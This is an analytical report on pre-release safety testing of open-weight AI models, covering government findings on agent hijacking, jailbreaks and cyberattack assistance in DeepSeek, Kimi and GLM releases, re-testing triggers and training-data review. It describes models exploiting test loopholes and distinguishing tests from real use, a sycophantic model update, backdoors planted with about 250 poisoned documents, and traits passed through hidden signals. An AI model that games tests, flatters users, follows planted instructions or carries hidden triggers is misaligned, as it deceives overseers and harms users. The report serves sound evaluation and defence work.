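DeepSeek's notice does not explain what caused the stray characters. Willison's *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* describes a simple way to look for a related kind of fault in earlier DeepSeek models, which is to ask the model to repeat each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary and see which ones it gets wrong. The model repeated one token, " Nameeee", as an emoji or a piece of mathematics. This method finds tokens that a model misreads, so it could easily have missed V3.1's fault, which was to put an ordinary character where it did not belong.

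A regression test would have been more suitable. DeepSeek could have given V3.1 and its predecessor the same English-language coding tasks and counted the Chinese characters in their file paths. A short script can do the counting, so most of the work is generating enough answers. If the fault appeared in one answer in a thousand, the testers would have needed about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

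### What government testers found

Much of the public evidence on recent Chinese open-weight models comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST. In September 2025 it published tests of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 alongside four American models. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes R1-0528 as the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. But agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than agents based on leading American models to follow instructions planted by prompt injection, which CAISI calls agent hijacking. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

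By then, R1-0528 had been public for four months. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, so the results apply to the files that people download. Some care is needed with the comparison because NIST published the results with a statement by the Commerce Secretary that "American AI dominates", and a White House plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. Still, the high jailbreak rate fits what Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had independently found for the original R1. DeepSeek could have run both kinds of test before release.

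Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. CAISI's next evaluation, reported on 12 December, found that the model's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. A review in English alone would have missed most of this. Moonshot may have intended the behaviour in Chinese, since Chinese rules restrict political content, but people who build Chinese-language products elsewhere would still want to know about it. Kimi K2 Thinking was less widely circulated than R1, with a tenth as many downloads a month after release.

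An outside evaluation does not always cover safeguards. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) published only results on capability and cost. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's it was level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which the model did badly. Leaked test questions in the training data could explain part of the gap. Overstating a model's abilities is less dangerous than understating them, but the choice of benchmarks alone can evidently shift how advanced a model appears by half a year.

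GLM-5.2 is the best documented case from 2026. Z.AI released the weights on 16 June, and CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with skills in cyberattack and defence similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Z.AI had reported no results on cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

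GLM-5.2's safeguards worked better on single questions than on longer agent tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) included 30 single questions about cyberattacks with a plainly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The assessment also included ten longer tasks in which an agent had to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack, and the model refused none of them. Someone who had tested only single questions would have thought the safeguards fairly strong.

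It is debatable whether the ten tasks exposed a fault, because defenders also write such attacks to find out how serious a flaw is, and the tasks did not state a malicious purpose. CAISI concludes only that the safeguards do not fully prevent the model from helping with offensive work. The model also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, although CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. Part of that difference may come from the closed American models' external filters, which CAISI left on. However, GLM-5.2 withstood every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried.

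All these results are for GLM-5.2 with its refusal training intact. CAISI did not test a copy with that training removed, and calls its findings a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The public evidence lacked a refusal test on agent tasks, though Z.AI may have run one without publishing it. Anyone could download the weights during the 31 days before CAISI's report.

Outsiders reported a similar weakness in Kimi K3 before the planned publication of its weights. Moonshot opened the model to users as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British government's AI Security Institute and CAISI reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing attacks or from carrying out offensive operations in a test environment.

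K3 was also more capable than GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that K3 could break into a well-protected company. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers could run only some of their cyber tests.

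Moonshot therefore had the finding four days before its deadline, enough time to postpone the release but hardly enough to retrain the model. By October, CBS News was describing K3 as Moonshot's most powerful open-weight model, so the assessment did not prevent publication. Neither account mentions whether Moonshot strengthened the safeguards before the release. The case shows that outside testers can produce a useful preliminary result within a week.

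### The cases side by side

The table lists the cases by the time from publication to the first public report or, for V3.1, to the correction. The last column gives the check that would probably have found the problem.

| Release | Problem | Time after publication | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Safeguards did not stop cyberattack tasks | 4 days before the weights were due | Refusal test on agent tasks, which outsiders ran in time |
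| WizardLM-2 | No toxicity test | Hours | Lock on the upload until all required results are on file |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Blocked none of 50 jailbreaks | Less than a month | Standard jailbreak test |
| GLM-5.2 | Never refused to develop browser attacks | 31 days | Refusal test on agent tasks |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Stray characters in code and text | About a month | Regression test on coding tasks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Political bias mainly in Chinese | 36 days | Same questions in several languages |
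| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Weak against hijacking and jailbreaks | 4 months | Standard hijacking and jailbreak tests |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Less secure code after political phrases | 10 months | Paired prompts that differ in one phrase |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Abuse images in the LAION-5B training data | More than a year | Hash matching before training |

A long delay does not necessarily mean that a problem was hard to find. R1-0528 had much the same weakness to jailbreaks as R1, yet the report on it took four months, while the report on R1 took less than one. Testers probably started on R1-0528 later after its release. The code-security fault was harder to find, because someone first had to suspect a connection between politics and programming.

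The table contains only problems that someone found and made public. Faults that nobody has noticed are likely to be the subtle ones, so the typical delay before discovery is probably longer than these cases suggest. Recent models may also look better than they are. Kimi K3 has been public for less than three months, so a fault that takes ten months to discover could not be in the table yet.

The selection of models is also uneven. Seven of the nine rows concern Chinese developers, partly because their models are popular and partly because CAISI was instructed to examine them. This is not evidence that Chinese developers are more careless than others. Few people test little-known models or the thousands of modified copies on Hugging Face, and nobody has counted the releases that passed similar tests. The cases therefore cannot be used to estimate the share of open-weight releases that contain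 a serious fault.

Few of the problems can be traced to haste. LAION's filter did not work well enough, and more time would not have helped without a better method. DeepSeek's frequent releases may have let the stray characters through, but because of them DeepSeek also corrected the problem within about a month. R1's failure to resist jailbreaks is hard to blame on lack of time, because a 50-prompt test would fit into almost any schedule.

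## Deciding which changes need a new safety review

Many of the faults described above would have shown up in tests that take a day or two. A full safety assessment takes much longer, and a developer that publishes every two months is unlikely to repeat all of it each time. Reviewers therefore start by deciding which of the previous version's results still hold for the new one. Delta evaluation means repeating only the tests whose results a change could have invalidated. It saves a lot of work, but a reviewer who misjudges a change may skip a test that would have exposed a problem.

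Z.AI's GLM-5.3 shows how easily this could happen. Z.AI announced the model on 14 August 2026, 59 days after it released GLM-5.2, and used the same base model for both. Yet by the company's figures, GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on a test of developing attacks on software.

### When an earlier result stops being valid

The most obvious reason to discard a safety result is a change to the weights. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of attempted hijacking than other open-weight models, though fewer than closed American ones. Four weeks after CAISI published this, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, a successor with different post-training. Reviewers can still rely on the finding for GLM-5.2, but they can only guess whether it applies to GLM-5.3 until they test that model.

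A test that worked for an earlier model can also be unreliable for a more capable one. Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in them. When Z.AI measured how well GLM-5.3 finds vulnerabilities, it removed the version history from the test environment and blocked most of the internet to stop the model from cheating. A developer that reuses an old test without such precautions may measure the new model's ability to cheat instead of the ability the test was designed to measure.

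A more capable model can be more dangerous even if its safety test results are unchanged. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's ten tasks on attacking the Chrome browser. A successor that also refused none but completed more of them would be more dangerous. Similarly, Tse and colleagues argue that DeepSeek-R1's stronger reasoning makes a successful jailbreak more useful to an attacker.

Some safety results go out of date even when the model hasn't changed, because people publish new jailbreaks and cheaper ways to remove safeguards. Tse and colleagues assess a model's capabilities together with the settings in which people will use it, who might misuse it, and how well society could withstand the harm. Under this approach, a model with the same capabilities could be acceptable to release one year but not the next, or could become acceptable if defences improve.

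### Five triggers for re-testing

In their framework for Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse and colleagues recommend that developers re-test the affected components after a material change instead of relying on the earlier assessment. The five kinds of change they list are in training data, post-training methods, architecture (the model's internal structure), tool use and agent capabilities, and mode of release.

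These triggers let a developer plan tests early, because it knows about most of the changes before it has any results. For example, a team that decides to add a new set of training tasks can reserve staff and computing time for the matching tests while the model is still in training.

The framework does not specify which tests each change requires. The table below suggests tests for each one, and its last two rows cover situations outside the five triggers.

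| Change | Earlier results in doubt | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data or its filters | Dangerous knowledge, bias, resistance to tampering | Questions on hazardous biology and chemistry; bias tests in several languages; tampering evaluation |
| Post-training data, rewards or methods | Refusals, behaviour towards users, skills that the training rewarded | Refusal, jailbreak and sycophancy tests; capability tests in the trained field and neighbouring ones; tampering evaluation |
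| Architecture or size | Nearly all | Full assessment |
| Tool use and agent capabilities | Refusals on long tasks, resistance to hijacking | Harmful agent tasks; prompt injection; simulated attacks on networks |
| Mode of release | Any result that relied on filters, monitoring or account checks | Refusal tests on the weights alone; tampering evaluation; comparison with available models |
| Number format, chat template or default settings | Results for other files or settings | Short refusal and capability tests on the files for publication |
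| None, but the last tests are old | Jailbreak and tampering results, estimate of marginal risk | Recent public attacks; new comparison with available models |

A change in pretraining data calls for a tampering evaluation because, in studies that Tse and colleagues cite, models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models with safeguards added later. If a new version uses a looser filter, an earlier finding that the model was hard to tamper with may no longer hold.

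Agent capabilities need long tests as well as short ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests specific cyber skills at four levels of difficulty, and separately tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-step attack through a simulated network. A new version of a model could do no better on the short tasks but get much further through the network because it loses track less often.

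Tse and colleagues argue that developers should treat an open-weight model as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because more people can modify it and nobody can monitor them all. A company that releases the weights of a model it previously hosted therefore needs to reassess its earlier conclusion that the risk was acceptable, even if the weights have not changed.

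The word "material" is harder to define. A team with a deadline has a reason to call its own change immaterial, so the developer should define the term before it knows what the next version contains. One workable rule is to treat any change on the list as material unless the developer can explain in writing why it could not have affected the corresponding results. Running a small fixed set of tests on every version would also help, since this requires few resources and can reveal effects that nobody predicted. Good results would not show that a change is harmless, though, since OpenAI's GPT-4o update did well in standard tests despite being sycophantic.

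### The European rule on modified models

European law also has a test for when a change matters, but uses it to decide who is responsible for the model. According to Tse and colleagues' summary of the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). Providers of openly licensed models with systemic risk must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity protections.

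The five triggers concern what a developer did, whereas the European rule concerns how the model changed as a result. The European rule has the advantage of counting a short training run with a large effect and excluding a long one with no effect. But a company has to test the modified model to find out whether it has become the provider, and if it runs no tests, it may take on these duties without knowing it. The term "significantly" is also as open to dispute as "material".

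If an outside company had made GLM-5.3 from the public weights of GLM-5.2, it would probably have become the provider, because a doubled score on attack development would be strong evidence of a significant change in capabilities. The rule is unlikely to apply to most people who repackage a model. By early September, Hugging Face listed 37 quantised copies of GLM-5.3 and three fine-tuned versions. Quantising normally adds no capability, but it can affect safeguards, which is a reason to repeat some tests.

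Z.AI's licence for GLM-5.3 requires some large companies to pass a security review before they use the model commercially. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, this applies to companies that offer the model to others as a hosted service and earn more than $10 billion in any twelve consecutive months, counting their affiliates. Z.AI conducts the review and decides what it covers. The clause may make the largest hosts more careful, but a small company could train GLM-5.3 further on cyberattacks and publish the result without any review under the licence.

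### Applying the triggers to GLM-5.3

Z.AI states in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that every improvement over GLM-5.2 came from post-training. It reports the following scores, among others.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known vulnerabilities) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench (developing attacks) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym (attack tasks completed out of 869, with limits of 2 and 6 hours) | 29 and 39 | 105 and 130 |
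| Terminal Bench 3.0 (agent tasks at a command line) | 4.6% | 28.3% |

ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, so GLM-5.3's score does not mean that it completed more than half of the attacks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in Z.AI's comparison, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, when the British and American institutes tested it on the 41 ExploitBench tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it 20 times on average. Z.AI's model card does not include this count for GLM-5.3.

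Differences in testing could also explain part of the improvement. Z.AI describes how it ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and ExploitGym but not how it obtained the scores for GLM-5.2, and nobody had independently verified the results when Z.AI announced them. Testing differences are unlikely to explain the whole increase, since the scores rose on several tests and Epoch AI later reported that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on Firefox.

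The training-data trigger would have applied before training began. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.AI had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to improve its ability to find vulnerabilities. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, its ability to exploit them grew more than Z.AI had intended. Cyber capability also developed faster than expected, according to the model card. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are closely related skills, so a reviewer who knew the training plan had reason to schedule tests of both.

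It is less clear whether the trigger for post-training methods would have applied. Z.AI reused its GLM-5.2 recipe on a larger and more varied set of practice environments. It had AI agents build environments and, for some tasks, the reward signals. Someone who took "methods" literally could conclude that the method hadn't changed and no new review was needed. The trigger works better if it also covers a large increase in the amount of training and any change in what earns a reward.

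The Terminal Bench result shows that agent capabilities changed. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's refusals and resistance to hijacking would therefore need repeating even if the new training had contained no cyber tasks. The mode of release also changed, as Z.AI first gave the model to selected security partners, then opened hosted access, and finally published the weights. The architecture trigger is the only one that would not have applied, because Z.AI did not alter the model's structure.

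### What version numbers would have missed

A developer might reserve full reviews for whole-number versions and give point releases a lighter check. That rule would have treated the step from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 as minor, as would a rule that required a review only for a new base model or more parameters. DeepSeek's major update to R1 in May 2025 kept the same number and only added a date to the end of the name.

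Version numbers can also make different models look alike. GLM-5.3-Flash has about 321 billion parameters, compared with 753 billion for GLM-5.3. DeepLearning.AI's article describes Flash as multimodal, while the larger model accepts only text. Z.AI had already offered Flash anonymously as Ox Alpha. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, dates the Flash weights to 27 August, a day before those of the larger model. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times, almost five times as often as the larger model, according to noze.

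Under a version-number rule, Z.AI could have relied on the larger GLM-5.3's safety results for Flash, but the framework's architecture trigger would have required a separate assessment of Flash. Z.AI may have carried one out, but its public explanation of the two-week delay concerned the larger model. For most people who downloaded a GLM-5.3 model in those first days, an assessment of Flash would have been more relevant than one of the larger model.

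### What Z.AI disclosed about the two weeks

When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, it said it would publish the weights about two weeks later, after completing security assessments and strengthening safeguards. It announced the release of the weights on 28 August. The Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) reports in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) that the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety assessment because of the model's advanced cyber capabilities. noze dates the files to 25 August, which would have left at most 11 days for the assessment before they became public.

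Z.AI also outlined its safeguards. According to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, they include systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Z.AI wanted these measures to block attacks but permit legitimate work such as fixing bugs, teaching and authorised security testing. It planned to limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users.

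Training is the only one of these safeguards that remains in the weights. Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the published model, according to Axios. Reviewers would therefore learn little about the downloadable model from an assessment of the hosted service with all its safeguards. Useful results would come from testing the weights alone, both as published and after further training to remove refusals.

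The *GLM-5.3* model card covers 16 benchmarks, three on cyber capability, with detailed notes on how Z.AI ran many of them. It gives no refusal rate, jailbreak or hijacking result, or tampering evaluation, and does not state what finding would have made Z.AI wait longer. Cornelißen concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved. For Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI published a preliminary assessment before the weights were due, so outsiders had some findings to examine.

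The work on safeguards also makes it unclear whether Z.AI tested the same model it published. If the company trained GLM-5.3 further after 14 August, the published weights differ from those it had announced, and the trigger for post-training changes applied again. The model card repeats the main cyber scores from the announcement, which may mean that Z.AI changed only the filters around its hosted service, or that it trained the model further without rerunning the benchmarks. The date it froze the release candidate would show which scores apply to the downloadable weights.

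The delay was still unusual. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights. Concordia AI wrote its framework with Z.AI, so Wagner is not fully independent, though this claim is easy to check. It is harder to tell whether a rule required the two-week delay. Z.AI described the assessment as an addition and the capability as unexpected, which suggests that the company was reacting to surprising test scores. A developer that waits for surprising scores will extend its review only if it happens to run the tests that produce them.

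### Small changes that add up

Z.AI's CyberGym figures show how small increases in risk could add up across releases without any one of them prompting a review. GLM-5.2 scored 77.2%, Kimi K3 80.0% and GLM-5.3 84.5%. If each developer compared its model with the best earlier one and accepted an increase of up to five percentage points without a new review, Kimi K3 would pass with an increase of 2.8 points and GLM-5.3 with 4.5. Together they would raise the score by 7.3 points, and the next developer would compare its model with the new score of 84.5%.

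The choice of test makes a large difference. On ExploitBench, the increases were 7.8 and 22.2 points, so the same limit would have triggered a closer examination of both models. Most of the models in Z.AI's comparison scored between 77.2% and 84.5% on CyberGym, where even a large gain in skill may add only a few points. Reviewers should therefore base limits on tests where scores still have room to rise.

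To prevent small changes from adding up to a large one without a full review, the developer compares each release candidate with the last fully reviewed version as well as with its immediate predecessor. If the limit is 10 points and every version gains 4, the third version is 12 points above the last fully reviewed one and needs a full review. If the developer compared each version only with its predecessor, the gain would never reach the limit. Tse and colleagues also recommend that developers periodically check whether the overall trend in capability calls for a different release threshold.

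A small marginal risk can justify publishing a model, but the developer needs a review to find out whether the risk is small. Developers can object that a fixed reference leads to more and more reviews as the whole field improves, even though each new model adds little marginal risk. If every developer relies on that argument, however, the total risk rises without anyone having examined it.

Small changes can also add up within a single release, as they did in the GPT-4o update. A team that marks each change as minor could miss their combined effect. The team should therefore run the tests in the table on the finished release candidate. If a problem appears, the team can test earlier versions of the model to find which change caused it.

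### Why training compute is a poor trigger

Another possible rule is to require a review when the new training uses more than a certain amount of compute, meaning total computation. The developer can estimate the figure in advance and an auditor can check it against records, so there is less to argue about than with a word like "material". Compute is also related to a model's size and capability, so a very large training run is a good reason for a full review.

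Developers take a risk when they treat a small fine-tuning run as harmless. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Such a run uses a tiny fraction of the original training compute, yet it could invalidate both the capability results and the tampering evaluation.

Developers also cannot tell from the amount of compute what a model learned. If a developer replaces a strict filter for biological texts with a loose one and trains on the same number of tokens, it uses the same amount of compute. Similarly, Z.AI could have spent similar resources on web design tasks in GLM-5.3's practice environments, and the model would probably have gained much less skill at attacking software. A compute threshold would have required a review of both versions or of neither.

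Other changes need no training. A developer can connect a model to new tools, rewrite its chat template or move it from a hosted service to a public download without altering its weights. Outsiders would also struggle to apply a compute rule to GLM-5.3, because its model card omits the amount of compute used for the new post-training. According to the card, the base model stayed the same and cyber capability rose faster than expected, which is enough to know that the earlier cyber tests needed repeating.

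## Reviewing the training data

Reviewers need to examine the training data because version numbers and compute totals reveal little about what a model learned. For most open-weight models, only the developer can do this thoroughly, because it keeps the data private. A pretraining dataset contains hundreds of millions of documents or more, so even the developer's reviewers can't read all of it. They rely on records, automatic searches and filters, and read only a small selection themselves.

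### Listing the sources and what changed

A reviewer first needs an inventory that lists every source with its origin, collection date, token count, languages and the step of training at which the developer used it. The inventory should also include the settings of every filter, since loosening a filter changes the dataset without adding a source.

For a new version, the most useful column in the data inventory records what changed since the last one. In a point release, the pretraining entries should be unchanged, so the reviewer can concentrate on post-training. If the inventory includes a hash of each data file, the reviewer can also check that the inventory describes the files the developer used.

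Public descriptions are much less detailed. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developer removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal details from the pretraining data, and future filtering will include detection "for individual harms". This suggests that the current version had no filter designed for a particular danger such as biological weapons. The filtering section does not give the amount of data removed, so if the next version adds such filters, readers may not be able to tell how much the data changed.

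### Matching against known illegal material

The developer can then compare the data with lists of material it must not use. For images, this means hash matching, which would have found the known abuse images behind the links in LAION-5B. For text and web pages, developers often block whole websites that carry a lot of adult or toxic content. Casper and colleagues describe this practice as common but not standardised, so two companies that both report blocking adult sites may have used very different lists.

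Developers should match the images against child protection organisations' lists before anyone browses or copies them, because possessing some of these images is a crime. They should also recheck old data they reuse, since the organisations keep adding to their lists and a dataset that passed last year could fail today.

If the software reports no matches, the data may be clean or the software may have failed. The reviewer can check whether the software works by adding a few harmless test images to the dataset and their hashes to the list it searches for. If the software misses them, its report of no matches is not evidence that the data is clean.

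### Filtering out hazardous knowledge

A scientific paper on how a virus became more contagious is legal, so lists of illegal material won't catch it. It probably comes from a respectable journal, and vaccine researchers may need it. To keep such knowledge out of a model, the developer needs a filter that classifies documents by subject.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on models they trained themselves. Their filter has two stages. The first searches for key terms that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining documents, stay in the dataset. In the second stage, a classifier estimates how likely each of the other documents is to contain the unwanted knowledge, and the filter drops those above a set probability. The classifier is a small language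 model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents.

The word search takes little computation and clears most of the data, so the classifier needed only an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train the model. The full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors. Cost is therefore a weak reason to skip this kind of filter, at least for a developer that is already paying for pretraining.

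O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. For the two main filtered models, they used only the word search on the pretraining data and removed every document with two or more listed terms, 8.42% of the total. Much of what they removed was harmless biology. For one of the two models, they also used the classifier, but only on the final 50 billion tokens. A reviewer who reads that a developer "filtered" its data should therefore ask which filtering stages the developer applied to which parts of the data.

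O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. The public version of this test is easy to game, because someone who always picks the longest of the four answers gets 46% right. The researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a version in which the model never saw the options together. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge and reasoning did not noticeably fall.

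The most important finding for open weights is that filtered models held up better against later retraining. O'Brien and colleagues trained them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards had been added after pretraining. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia text did not bring the filtered knowledge back, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a hazardous topic. Many users fine-tune published models for ordinary purposes, so a safeguard that survives such fine-tuning is valuable even if a determined attacker can get past it.

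An attack of 10,000 steps still takes little computing, about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more. They expect finding good data to be harder. The research dataset they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous one would need rarer expertise.

The filter also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. This is a serious gap for agents that can search the web. O'Brien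 and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the text without the model, but this is less reassuring if the person needs the model to explain the text.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to a leading open-weight model such as GLM-5.3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters as the models in the study. Those models were also not trained to follow instructions. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters.

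Filtering out toxic language works less well than filtering out scientific knowledge. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a pipeline that scores each document for harmful content in two ways and keeps the higher score, so it misses fewer unsafe texts but flags more safe ones. Models trained on data filtered this way were sometimes easier to attack with prompts than models trained on unfiltered data, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can learn tendencies such as rudeness or compliance from almost any text, whereas precise technical facts come from a few documents that a filter can remove. If they are right, filtering out toxic text is poor evidence that a model will refuse dangerous requests, and it may make refusal training harder because the model has seen less of what it should refuse.

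### Why filtering seemed to do little for gpt-oss

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. To see whether this had mattered, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. They trained both to stop refusing and expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but it did not. They conclude that the filtering "did not lead to easy wins", though they add that attackers may not gain much by putting the missing biology text back.

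Casper and colleagues compared the two studies and think the success of filtering may depend on how a developer does it, but they had too few published details for a precise comparison.

The most obvious difference is that O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a whole subject, while OpenAI halved part of it. A model trained on 50 documents containing a fact, instead of 100, will probably still learn it. The comparison also covers only the halved datasets. Wallace and colleagues do not say that o4-mini was trained without the GPT-4o filters, and if both models had them, the result doesn't show whether those filters work. The tests differed too, since some of OpenAI's required finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, which takes reasoning as well as memory.

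A developer could tell these explanations apart by training two small models that differ only in the filter, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini cannot do this, because the two products may differ in many ways that nobody outside OpenAI knows about. Comparing a pair of small models gives a reviewer better evidence that a filter works than a description of the filter does.

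### What a random sample can miss

Developers can also have people read a random sample of the remaining documents. This works well for common problems. If 1% of documents contain private medical details, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

Random sampling works badly for finding rare bad documents. Suppose that 250 documents in a dataset of one billion are bad, and the developer checks a random million. The sample would contain 0.25 bad documents on average, so the chance of finding none is about e^−0.25, or 78%. At a minute per document, reading the sample would take one person more than eight working years. A 95% chance of finding at least one would require checking about 12 million documents. If the million documents turn out to be clean, the developer can be 95% confident only that the full dataset contains fewer than about 3,000 bad ones.

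Automatic classifiers can scan every document, but the rarity of bad documents causes a different problem. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless document in a thousand would flag about a million in this dataset, and the 250 bad ones would be mixed in with them.

Such small numbers matter because of a result from Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studies data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to teach a model a hidden behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. They chose a harmless behaviour, in which the model writes gibberish whenever a certain phrase appears and otherwise behaves normally.

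The attack worked at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. In these experiments, success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their percentage of the data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger phrase was present. Ordinary safety tests would probably miss this behaviour because they do not contain the phrase.

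The largest model tested was small by today's standards, and nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough for one with hundreds of billions of parameters. Souly and colleagues put the documents straight into the training data, so they did not measure how many would get through a developer's filters. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the planted behaviour.

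The inventory can make sampling much more effective. If the 250 documents all came from one new source of a million documents, a random sample of 12,000 from that source would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Sampling the full dataset would require a thousand times as much reading for the same chance. Reviewers should sample separately from each new source, and more heavily from those that strangers can edit. This would fail if an attacker spread the documents across many old sources, and a reader might not recognise a planted document anyway. Reviewers should read post-training data most closely because there is less of it and, as Souly and colleagues note, outside contractors often write it.

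### Searching for test questions

Benchmark questions and their answers often end up on the web, and from there in training data. A model can then score well from memory. For most capabilities, this only makes the model look stronger than it is. The problem is more serious for safety tests, because a model that has seen the questions and approved refusals from a public refusal test could pass it and still comply with the same requests when they are reworded.

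The developer can search the training data for long runs of words that also occur in the test questions. It should do this for the post-training data too, where a single copied question has more influence. The search misses translations and paraphrases, so the developer also needs tests that it has never published, or that others wrote after it finished collecting data. If it finds a match, it can remove the document before training or leave the question out of the results, and it should say which in the model card.

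### Keeping a record of text written by models

Much training data now comes from other AI models, which write sample answers, solve problems step by step and produce code. Training a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs is called distillation. A smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers inherited most of R1's political biases, as would be expected if the answers themselves were biased. But a student may also inherit traits that nobody can see in the teacher's text.

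Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call this subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a student model on them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

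Another version of the experiment used a teacher fine-tuned on insecure code, which had made it behave badly in many ways unrelated to code. The teacher wrote worked solutions to school mathematics problems, and a filter removed any that were wrong or showed signs of bad behaviour. A student trained on the remaining solutions still gave harmful or hostile answers to about 8% of neutral questions, compared with under 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

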